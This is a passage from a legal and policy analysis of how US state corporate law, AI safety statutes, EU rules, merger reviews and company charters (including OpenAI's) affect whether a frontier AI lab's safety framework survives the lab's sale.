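Companies that leave Delaware often choose Nevada or Texas, where managers have more protection. By default, a director or officer of a Nevada corporation pays damages only for a breach that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Under Nevada's statute, directors may also weigh the interests of employees, customers and society when they consider a sale, and courts may not let other states' rulings override the statute's text. A Nevada board therefore faces much less legal risk than an ordinary Delaware board if it takes a lower bid from a safer buyer. It can also ignore safety, because the statute gives employees, customers and the public no right to sue.

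Texas passed its own reform, Senate Bill 29, in May 2025. Stockholders who sue the managers of a listed Texas company must now prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. The company can also require stockholders to own a minimum stake, which it can set as high as 3%, before they sue on its behalf. At a company worth $20 billion, a 3% stake is worth $600 million. Differences between state laws already matter for AI companies, since SpaceX is a Texas corporation and xAI was a Nevada one when SpaceX bought it.

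### What recusal requires in practice

Section 144 does not require recusal. An interested executive can propose a deal, negotiate it and vote for it, and the safe harbour still applies if the disinterested directors know about his role and approve the deal carefully and in good faith. Recusal makes it easier to show that the directors acted carefully and in good faith, provided the board enforces it.

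In *Dodiya v. Franklin* (Will, 2026), a stockholder alleges that the board of Whole Earth Brands, which makes plant-based sweeteners, mishandled a conflict of interest in the company's sale. Martin Franklin owned the buyer, and his son Michael was Whole Earth's chief executive. The judge had to take the stockholder's allegations as true at this early stage, so the facts may look different at trial.

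In January 2023, ten days after becoming interim chief executive of Whole Earth, Michael Franklin allegedly sent his father's investment firm a confidential 54-page valuation of the company. It put the shares at $9.73 each, when they were trading at $3.84. By June the firm had built up a 19.8% stake, and his father offered $4.00 a share for the rest. Michael Franklin recused himself at the board meeting the next day.

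The board asked the chief executive to sign a promise that he would stay out of sale discussions, not seek or use confidential information about the sale, and not share anything confidential with his father. He refused, so the board put him on paid leave. He resigned as chief executive in October but stayed on the board. Within weeks he received board papers containing unpublished financial results. He also attended a meeting where the special committee reported on his father's bid. His father eventually paid $4.875 a share.

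Will found it reasonably conceivable that the board had been grossly negligent, because it gave him access again despite knowing about the leak and the refusal. She therefore would not dismiss the case under the safe harbour for approval by directors. The stockholders' vote did not justify dismissal either, because the company had told stockholders that he received no information about the sale process.

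Whole Earth's charter nevertheless protected the directors from damages for carelessness, and Will dismissed the claims against five of the seven. The claims against Michael Franklin and the executive chairman, Irwin Simon, survived. Simon sat on the special committee and had allegedly negotiated a $1.4 million consulting contract with the buyer in secret.

The case suggests some practical rules for a developer's board:

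- Recusal should begin when the executive first has a personal reason to favour a buyer, which may be months before a formal bid. Will held that stepping aside later does not cure earlier disloyalty.
- Someone has to take over the executive's work. A committee can negotiate through its chair or a banker, but it also needs an officer to prepare forecasts and answer bidders' questions. That officer should report to the committee. Michael Franklin allegedly ordered Whole Earth's finance chief to send confidential material to his father's firm.
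- The committee needs its own advisers. Whole Earth's committee hired Jefferies, a bank that had just handled a $550 million share offering for one of Martin Franklin's companies. The bank's memo about its past work for him allegedly left out a $1.85 billion acquisition on which it was advising at the time.
- The board should set written limits on contact with bidders and keep the executive's copies of board papers free of anything about the sale. It should also keep records. Whole Earth's committee allegedly kept minutes for only two of its twenty meetings.

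A frontier developer may find it hard to replace a conflicted executive, because the few people who understand its models well enough to value them may all be hoping for jobs with the buyer. In that case the committee could hire outside technical experts, but the developer would have to trust them with its most sensitive research.

### What stockholders and the public learn

Federal securities rules require much fuller disclosure from listed companies than from private ones. A listed company that asks stockholders to approve a merger must first send them a proxy statement, a document that explains the deal. Under Schedule 14A of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, the statement must describe any substantial interest the company's directors and executive officers have in the deal, apart from gains they share equally with other holders of the same stock. Regulation M-A, the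 SEC's rules for merger documents, also requires a history of the contacts and negotiations between the parties, from which stockholders can learn who first approached whom.

Another rule, Item 402(t), requires a table of what each top executive will receive because of the deal. The table gives dollar amounts for cash payments, shares that vest early, pension gains, perks and tax reimbursements, whether they arise from contracts or unwritten understandings. Stockholders also get a nonbinding vote on much of this pay.

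The table leaves out pay under genuine employment agreements for work after the deal, so a large retention package might appear only in the written description of executives' interests. An offer that nobody has accepted, like the pay proposal Haley received, may not count as an agreement or understanding. Delaware's duty to disclose material facts before a vote may still require the company to reveal it.

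When a controller or other insider takes a listed company private, Rule 13e-3 also requires him to state whether he believes the deal is fair to the outside stockholders and explain why. He must describe the alternatives he considered, file any outside reports on the price, and disclose plans for material changes to the company's business. Those plans could include dropping a safety framework, but he would have to disclose this only if the change was material to the business, and the purpose would be to help investors judge the price.

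Holders of private shares usually get none of these documents. Delaware law entitles them to notice of a merger vote and at least a summary of the agreement, and the same duty to disclose material facts applies. But a few large investors can often approve a merger by written consent, and the smaller holders learn of it afterwards. Employees who own shares may know little about what their chief executive will earn.

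Tax law leads many private companies to disclose executives' deal-related pay to stockholders. Executives can face a 20% federal tax on very large payments triggered by a sale. A private company can spare them this tax if holders of more than 75% of the voting power approve the payments after adequate disclosure, not counting shares held by the executives who would receive them.

The public has no right to any of this information when the target is a private developer. When the developer is listed, people who own no shares can read the proxy statement but cannot vote on the deal. None of the SEC rules described here specifically requires disclosure of what will happen to a company's safety commitments.

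### Public benefit corporations

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*). Anthropic uses this form, as does OpenAI's main for-profit company. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The section makes no exception for the sale of the company.

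The duty to balance is easy to satisfy. A director meets it by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If a director without a conflict fails to balance properly, that failure is not disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says so, and a charter can therefore protect the director from damages. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more.

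People who are supposed to benefit from the company's purpose cannot enforce it, and under the statute directors owe them no duty because of their interest in that purpose. Under Section 367, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the competing interests, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Stockholders of a private developer worth $20 billion would therefore need $400 million in shares to sue, but only $2 million if the same developer went public.

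The timing is also awkward, because the plaintiffs must own the shares on the day they sue. A cash merger takes away everyone's shares when it closes, so a stockholder who objects to the board's balancing would apparently have to sue before then.

Until 2020, Delaware required approval from two-thirds of the voting stock to merge a public benefit corporation into an ordinary company (JD Supra, *2020 Delaware General Corporation Law*). Amendments that year cut the threshold to a majority, both for these mergers and for removing public benefit status by changing the charter (Skadden, *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020). The old rule covered mergers in which shareholders swapped their shares for shares in an ordinary company, so it apparently gave no extra protection against a cash buyer. A company can still set a higher threshold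 in its own charter.

### When the higher bidder will drop the safety framework

In a variation on the earlier example, the AI lab has the same two cash bids, $20 billion from A and $22 billion from B, but A offers the chief executive no grant. A will keep the lab's safety framework, while B has told the board that it will scrap the framework after closing. No director has a conflict of interest, and the board discloses everything to stockholders.

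As in the earlier example, an ordinary Delaware board could choose A only for reasons that affect the value or certainty of the bids. It could ask B to promise to keep the framework, and could safely accept that promise if B did not lower its price. But if B wanted to pay $1 billion less in return, the directors would struggle to explain why their stockholders should pay for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

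The legal risk of dropping the framework would be a weak argument for the board to make. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, it would take 2,000 fines to match the $2 billion price gap, and B would bear those fines because it would own the lab by then. Stockholders who sell for cash do not share in the losses if the lab later causes harm. They would have more reason to care about that harm if B paid in its own shares.

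Directors who choose A purely to protect the public could also lose their charter's protection from damages, because a charter cannot protect them when they act in bad faith. In the Whole Earth case, Will explained that a board can be careful and still act in bad faith by deliberately advancing interests other than the corporation's. The board's safest way to keep the framework is to decide early not to sell, since Delaware law does not oblige a company to accept an attractive offer. Even then, the stockholders could elect new directors who would sell.

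The board of a public benefit corporation could choose A if it studied both bids, considered how the framework helps the people it protects, and concluded that this benefit was worth giving up about 9% of the higher price. A reasonable person could approve that decision, which is all Section 365 requires. The board could also choose B, perhaps because it thought the framework did little good or the extra $2 billion mattered more. The statute would probably protect that choice too.

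The stockholders could still overturn a decision in favour of A by voting down the merger or selling their shares directly to B. If the board chose B, a stockholder with 2% could argue that the directors had not balanced the interests properly, but few investors would pay lawyers to get a lower price for their own shares. A safety researcher who owned 0.1% of the lab, worth $20 million at A's price, could not bring the claim alone.

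Suppose A also offers the chief executive the $150 million grant from the earlier example. He could cite A's safety promise to justify choosing the bid that pays him more. Recusal works well here because it lets directors without a grant judge the safety argument on its merits.

Without the grant, recusal does not protect the framework. An ordinary board can follow every rule on conflicts and disclosure and still lose the framework by selling to B, because its duties are to the company and its stockholders, who receive an extra $2 billion.

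### When a nonprofit owns the developer

Nonprofit law differs because a charity has no stockholders to enrich. California's rules are important because many AI companies operate there. Its Corporations Code defines self-dealing as a transaction between a charity and one of its directors, or a party in which a director has a material financial interest. Without the attorney general's approval, such a deal must benefit the charity and be fair and reasonable to it. The board must also know the material facts, approve the deal in advance without counting the interested director's vote, and conclude after investigating that the charity could not have got better terms with reasonable effort.

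These conditions are stricter than Delaware's safe harbour, under which careful, disinterested approval can be enough without proof that the price was fair. The attorney general can also enforce them by suing over self-dealing, and a court can order the director to return his profits.

A California charity must also give the attorney general at least 20 days' written notice before it sells substantially all its assets. The notice gives the state time to object before the buyer takes over. The attorney general can consider whether the sale serves the charity's purpose, so if that purpose is safe AI, what happens to a safety framework could be relevant. The charity must continue to use the money from the sale for that purpose, but the buyer does not have to use the models for it.

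The rules cover less when the charity owns a developer only through shares. If the developer sells its models, the charity itself has sold nothing and may not have to give notice. California's rules for its own nonprofit corporations also may not apply directly to OpenAI's nonprofit, because it is incorporated in Delaware. California's attorney general still reviewed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, using the state's power to supervise charitable assets.

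## What AI safety laws and merger reviews ask of a buyer

California's attorney general can also enforce the state's AI safety law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which covers developers whether or not a charity owns them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules for the most capable models. All of them allow a developer to be sold, and none requires the buyer to keep the developer's safety framework unchanged. But some duties continue after a sale, and a sale sometimes creates new ones.

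The texts of these laws show what developers must do, which may differ from what they do. There is also little experience with the laws so far, because California's took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and some of Illinois's main duties start only in 2028.

### Which developers the state laws cover

SB 53, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates are the people and companies that control it, those it controls, and those under the same control. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds.

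Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models are this big now, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also says the three states' laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer has its offices.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model that gives details such as the model's intended uses. The developer must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the laws define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework.

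Counting affiliates' revenue stops a big company from avoiding the framework duty by keeping its AI work in a small subsidiary. Revenue from a founder's other businesses can also count. Musk controlled SpaceX before it bought xAI, and if he also controlled xAI, SpaceX's revenue already counted towards xAI's threshold before the sale.

### How a buyer can replace the framework

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics that a framework must cover. They include the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased model weights. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards.

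If a new owner has the framework rewritten and the change is a "material modification", the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define that phrase. The law also sets no standard for an adequate justification and does not require anyone to approve the change. A buyer could probably comply by closing its purchase on June 1, adopting a weaker framework the same day, and publishing it on July 1 with the explanation that all its subsidiaries now follow one policy.

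The developer must follow its existing framework until it changes that framework, so a buyer that dismissed the testing team in June and rewrote the framework in September could be in breach until then. The buyer also could not tell customers that the old tests continued, because the law bans materially false statements about compliance unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The buyer can weaken the framework but cannot abolish it as long as the developer remains large.

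The justification is useful to outsiders, who can compare the two versions and ask why the developer dropped a test, but they can do little more. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) confirms that the attorney general enforces the law's civil penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws explicitly give private parties no right to sue.

### New York's lost transfer clause

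An early print of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the State Senate, would have dealt with sales directly. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model and kept none, "the receiving person shall be considered the large developer", with all of a large developer's duties.

The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that has no transfer clause. As in California, the duties fall on whoever trained the model. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the original Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments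 she signed in March 2026 brought the Act into line with California's law.

The loss matters most when a buyer purchases a model without the company that made it. Suppose the seller trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the buyer fine-tunes it with another 10²⁵. The model's total is 2.1 × 10²⁶, well above the threshold. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power that person "has used, or intends to use", and the buyer has used a tenth of the threshold. The attorney general could argue that the model's total counts, and the buyer could argue that only its own share does. A buyer that ran the model without training it further would have a stronger case.

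A buyer that is already a large frontier developer would find it harder to argue that its framework doesn't cover a model it buys, because the framework must apply to its "frontier models", which would presumably include the purchased model.

### What the states learn about owners

New York replaced the clause with a filing requirement. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement lists only holders of 50% or more of the developer. A listed company that buys a whole developer would therefore appear, but its shareholders usually would not.

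The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the reported information changes materially. After a share purchase or a reverse triangular merger, the developer still owns its model, but its list of owners changes, which should be enough to require a new filing. A licence-and-hire deal might change neither who owns the model nor who owns the developer.

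The state learns from the filing who owns the developer, but not what the new owner plans to do with the developer's safety framework. The Act sets no deadline in days for the renewal and does not require notice before a sale closes. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so a developer that failed to file for a year would owe $365,000, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs.

New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act and consider additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps use that power to ask a new owner about its safety plans, but it could not easily stop the owner from changing them, because the Act lets a large developer modify its framework.

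Illinois has a similar filing rule with yearly renewal. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 is the first to require an annual independent audit. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before the governor signed it, audits start in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large if that is later. It also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits a fee that depends on the result.

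The auditor must describe material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with any permitted redactions. An audit could therefore expose a buyer that kept a strict framework on its website but dismissed the people who applied it. It would be less useful against a buyer that openly adopted a weak framework, because the auditor checks compliance with the law, and a weak framework can meet the law's requirements.

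Safety staff who stay after the sale also have some protection under the Illinois bill, which bars a developer from punishing them for telling the authorities about a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. An employee who objects to a lawful change in the framework would need to show reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists.

### A federal bill with minimum standards

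In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a bill in July 2026 that would place tighter limits on a buyer. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as part of a broader draft the pair had already released. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A buyer could still rewrite the framework, but the new version would have to meet those requirements.

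The bill counts a developer as large if, together with its affiliates, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For very large developers, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A very large developer would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate and to report at least every six months. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complied with its legal duties. This verifier would also judge whether the developer's measures were good enough, so a weaker framework would be much harder to get approved.

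The bill tests a developer's size on the first day of each month. If a very large company bought a small frontier lab on March 10, the lab would qualify on April 1 and have at least 90 days to hire a verifier. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day, so a 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance.

The bill's definition of an affiliate may need fixing. State laws include companies that control a developer "directly or indirectly", while the bill covers only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it could miss a parent that owns a lab directly, as usually happens after a reverse triangular merger. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a buyer's lawyers would notice it.

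The bill would also require an updated ownership statement by the day a frontier model changes hands, with a penalty of $10,000 a day. That deadline is earlier than the state laws clearly require, but too late for the government to influence the terms of the sale.

### European duties after a sale

The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, broadly the company that develops or commissions the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it covers more labs that might be sold.

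Providers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a signatory's framework to be at least "state-of-the-art". The company must explain in its framework which risks it considers acceptable and which safeguards it would need at each level of risk. It must also keep a changelog of how and why each update changed the framework, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update.

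A signatory must also reassess its framework at least every 12 months once its model is on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". The code's examples include safeguards that are likely to become much less effective. They don't include a change of owner, but a buyer's plan to close the safety team would seem to qualify. Since the rule covers future problems, the developer might have to start the reassessment before the sale closes.

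These terms are tougher than the American state laws, mainly because a regulator sees the full text and can compare it with the state of the art. Their weakness is that signing is voluntary. A buyer that took over a lab's models without having signed would still have the Act's duties as a provider, but it could try to show compliance in another way.

After a share purchase, the lab normally remains the provider. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes European Commission guidelines that treat later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life. The lab therefore cannot claim after the sale that further training has produced a new model with a clean record. The passage does not cover a separate company that buys the weights and develops them for itself.

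### A small lab bought by a large company

Suppose a lab with $80 million in annual revenue has trained one model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and published a voluntary safety framework. In 2027, a software company with $60 billion in revenue buys all the lab's shares.

Before the sale, the lab is a frontier developer but not a large one. California and New York require it to publish basic reports about new models and report serious safety incidents, but not to have a framework. When the sale closes, the software company becomes the lab's affiliate, and the lab apparently becomes a large developer. The lab might argue that revenue its parent earned before the purchase should not count, which would postpone the change until the next calendar year, but neither law contains that exception.

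The sale would then increase the lab's legal duties. The lab would have to publish and follow a framework, and send both states summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. If the lab kept its voluntary framework and that framework covered the required topics, the lab would be legally bound to follow it. The buyer therefore has a reason to read the framework carefully during negotiations and to replace anything it dislikes as soon as it takes over.

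If the lab's model took only 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the lab is not a frontier developer, and the buyer's revenue makes no difference. If the lab later adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the state laws apply. Until then, the buyer can drop the voluntary framework without telling either state. However, the EU's rules would already cover the model if the lab offered it there.

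### A large lab whose staff leave

Suppose a lab had $2 billion in revenue in 2026. In March 2027 its chief executive and most of its researchers join a larger company, which takes a non-exclusive licence to the lab's model.

California and New York still treat the lab as a large frontier developer because it has trained a frontier model and had enough revenue the year before. It must keep following its framework, even if the people who ran the tests have left. If it can no longer run the tests, it can publish a less demanding framework. Once its revenue falls below $500 million for a full calendar year, it no longer needs a framework, even if customers still use its model. A large licence fee would probably count as revenue, so it could delay this exemption by a year.

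Illinois may stop covering the lab sooner than the other two states. Its engrossed bill defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains" a frontier model, while the other two states use "has trained". A lab that had stopped training could argue that it no longer meets the Illinois definition. A court might well reject this argument, because the bill also regulates developers that deploy and operate models.

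The company that hired the researchers does not take over any of the lab's duties. If it already trains frontier models, it has its own duties and framework. If it does not, it becomes a frontier developer only when its new staff begin a large enough training run. Until then, the state laws let it use the licensed model in its products without a framework. New York's old transfer clause would not have applied here, because it covered only transfers in which the original developer gave up all its rights.

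Under European law, the original lab remains the provider of its existing model. If the lab signed the code, losing its safety staff would be a strong reason to reassess its framework. The hiring company would become the provider of any new models it developed and put on the European market.

### Competition reviews

Safety laws regulate the developer, while competition authorities can review the deal itself and sometimes stop it. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before they close a large acquisition. *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line* (Patel, 2026) reports that in 2026, deals above $133.9 million generally need a filing if the parties are big enough, and deals above $535.5 million need one whatever the parties' size.

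The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days, before the buyer may take control. Patel cites a record $5.6 million penalty against three oil producers that broke this rule. A buyer therefore cannot order a lab to abandon its safety tests while the agencies review the purchase, but this protection ends once the deal closes.

A deal is exempt from filing if the same person already controls both companies, which generally means holding at least half of the votes or a contractual right to choose at least half of the board. Patel suggests that SpaceX may have relied on this exemption to buy xAI. Musk held 79% of SpaceX's votes, but the companies had not published enough about xAI's governance to show whether he met the test there, and neither had said whether it had filed. The exemption makes sense for competition, since two companies with one owner are unlikely to compete hard, but it is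 less suitable for safety because the owner can still merge a lab into a company with different policies and managers.

An exempt deal can still be illegal. The Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and the agencies can sue after closing. Patel describes how this might apply to SpaceX and xAI. If SpaceX built data centres in orbit that rival AI developers came to need, it could favour xAI by denying those rivals access. This theory depends on an unproven technology, as Patel admits, and does not concern xAI's safety commitments.

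Safety could enter a competition case only indirectly. Authorities consider quality as well as price, so they could argue that two labs compete to offer safer models and would stop doing so if they merged. They would need evidence that customers choose models partly for their safety. The argument might work for errors and data leaks, which hurt customers directly. It would be harder to prove for protection against biological weapons, because most of the people it protects are not customers.

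Licence-and-hire deals often use a non-exclusive licence, partly because it helps them avoid a merger filing. The FTC has long treated some exclusive licences as asset purchases, but it generally does not treat non-exclusive licences that way. The FTC could still investigate such a deal after closing, but it would have to show harm to competition.

In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled that Microsoft had acquired enough of Inflection's business, by hiring its team and licensing its technology, for the deal to count as a merger. It cleared the deal without conditions because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. The CMA can therefore review a licence-and-hire deal, but its test is still about competition. Ministers can intervene in mergers on a few public-interest grounds, such as media plurality and financial stability. AI safety is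 not one of them, though ministers could add it with Parliament's approval.

### National security reviews

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign acquisitions of American businesses for threats to national security. It can negotiate conditions, and the president can block a deal. Patel lists separation of staff, government-approved security officers and regular audits as possible conditions.

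CFIUS could reasonably require the buyer to keep the lab's security measures and restrict access to dangerous capabilities, because a foreign government might want to steal the lab's model weights or use its models to plan cyberattacks. It would have less reason to preserve a safety commitment unrelated to national security.

CFIUS normally can't review a purchase by an American buyer. Patel raises the possibility that it could examine the SpaceX deal because of reported Chinese investment in SpaceX, but he acknowledges that there was no foreign buyer. An American company could therefore buy a frontier lab and drop its safeguards without CFIUS reviewing the deal.

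The UK's National Security and Investment Act has a wider reach, since it covers British buyers as well as foreign ones. Buyers must notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of work in sensitive sectors, including AI. The Act also lets the government examine purchases of assets, such as code and technical know-how, and covers some licences. The government could therefore review a licence-and-hire deal involving a British lab even if no shares changed hands. It can block a deal, undo it or attach conditions, but only to address a risk to national security.

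It is unclear whether any authority has ever made a buyer keep a developer's safety framework as a condition of approval. The CMA's decision on Inflection contained no such condition, but one decision is little evidence about the others. The British government publishes notices of its final orders under the 2021 Act, so the outline of any such condition would be public. CFIUS generally keeps its agreements confidential, so it could have required a buyer to continue safety tests without the public knowing.

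### The laws and reviews compared

| Law or review | Trigger | Effect on the buyer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer trains a model above 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty also needs $500 million in group revenue | Must have the acquired developer follow its framework, or publish and justify a new one | The buyer can weaken the framework; a buyer of weights alone may not count as the developer |
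| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same thresholds; new filing when the model's ownership or the reported owners change | Same framework duty, and the state learns who the new owner is | No transfer clause, and no questions about safety plans |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 2027 | Same thresholds and similar filing rule | Annual independent audit as well as a framework | The auditor checks legal compliance, and a weak framework can comply |
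| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic-risk model on the EU market, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A provider must manage the risks; a signatory must explain changes to the AI Office | The code is voluntary, and a sale is not a listed reason to reassess |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | 10²⁶ operations, plus group revenue and AI spending | Frameworks must meet federal minimums; verifiers judge the largest developers | Not law as introduced; its definition of affiliates may miss direct parents |
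| US competition law | Large purchase of shares or assets for premerger notice; possible harm to competition for a lawsuit | May have to wait, change the deal or abandon it | Same-owner deals and many licences need no filing; safety matters only if it affects competition |
| UK competition law | A merger, including some licence-and-hire deals, that meets tests of size or market share | May have to accept conditions or abandon the deal | AI safety is not a public-interest ground |
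| CFIUS | Foreign control of, or certain investments in, an American business | May have to accept security conditions | Usually no power over American buyers; agreements are confidential |
| UK National Security and Investment Act | Control of a company or asset with a UK connection that may threaten national security | May need approval or have to accept conditions | Safety commitments matter only if they affect national security |

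## What company charters say about a sale

None of the laws and reviews described so far makes anyone responsible for keeping a developer's safety framework in place through a sale. A developer can arrange this itself by using its charter to give someone other than the ordinary stockholders the power to refuse a buyer. OpenAI gave that power to a charity, and Anthropic divided it between an independent trust and its founders. xAI belongs to SpaceX, where Elon Musk has most of the votes. For each company, it matters who must approve a sale, who can block one, and whether anything binds the buyer afterwards.

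### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2018 it published a statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote most of the statement while he worked at OpenAI, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The company's legal charter is a separate document, which Delaware calls a certificate of incorporation.

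OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. OpenAI could help by lending the rival staff, licensing models to it or merging with it, so the promise could be a reason to sell. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to AGI, and the promise does not cover a sale to a buyer that cares little about safety.

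Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers at two advocacy groups, found that the promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. OpenAI had said little publicly about how it now viewed the promise.

### The OpenAI Foundation's power over a sale

OpenAI added a for-profit business to raise money and later tried to free it from the nonprofit's control. According to Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, the original restructuring plan was for a typical public benefit corporation and an entirely separate nonprofit that would do charitable work. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

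*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. A stockholder with 26% would normally lose a contested vote, but the Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the holder of Class N has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The holder can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe this power as "sole", so other stockholders may also have some power to remove them.

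The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it signs or completes a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or sells material assets. In investors' contracts, the term usually means a merger that changes control of a company, or a sale or exclusive licence of substantially all its assets. The memorandum leaves the exact definition to other documents. "Material assets" is broader than "substantially all" assets, the test in Delaware's statute, so OpenAI might need approval to sell one important model even if it kept several others.

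Another term requires the Foundation's approval for any charter change that would disproportionately harm Class N, "including by way of merger or otherwise". Those words matter because Delaware courts have generally held that a class's right to vote on charter changes does not cover changes made by a merger unless the charter mentions mergers.

A buyer could try to bypass the Foundation by buying everyone else's shares, but even if it acquired 74% of the company, it could not appoint any directors. A licence-and-hire deal would be harder for the Foundation to stop, because it may not count as a sale of assets. The Foundation could replace directors who supported the licence but could not make the researchers stay.

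The Foundation also has a financial interest in the price. Suppose a foundation owned 26% of the AI lab from the earlier examples, which had cash bids of $20 billion from A and $22 billion from B. Bid B would bring the foundation $520 million more. Its directors must further the mission, but they could argue for A because it would keep the safety framework, or for B because the extra money could pay for grants, including grants for safety research. Not For Private Gain estimates that the stake held by OpenAI's Foundation is worth close to $200 billion, so a bid that valued it 10% higher would add about $20 billion to what the Foundation can spend.

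Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people would consider a bid on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreements with the attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who serve only on its board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

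### What the attorneys general can do about a sale

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company. It must do the same before it agrees to change the company's mission, materially reduce the rights of Class N, or move either organisation's headquarters out of California.

This notice should reach the attorney general before the parties sign a merger agreement, because the company needs the Foundation's consent to sign. Competition authorities usually receive their filings after signing. The 21-day period begins only once the notice contains all the material facts, which discourages OpenAI from leaving out awkward details. If the Foundation filed a complete notice on June 1, it could consent on June 22. In the meantime, the attorney general could hire outside experts at the Foundation's expense.

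California's attorney general could not veto the sale under his memorandum with OpenAI. If OpenAI ignored his objections, he would have to go to court. Disputes over the memorandum's terms go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. He also reserved all his other rights, including the state's general powers over charities.

The 21-day notice rule may not cover a sale of assets. Selling OpenAI's models and code would require the Foundation's approval, but it would not change who controls the company, and asset sales are not on the list of events that require notice. The attorney general could argue that selling nearly all of the assets amounts to a change of control. California's separate notice rule for charities has a similar gap.

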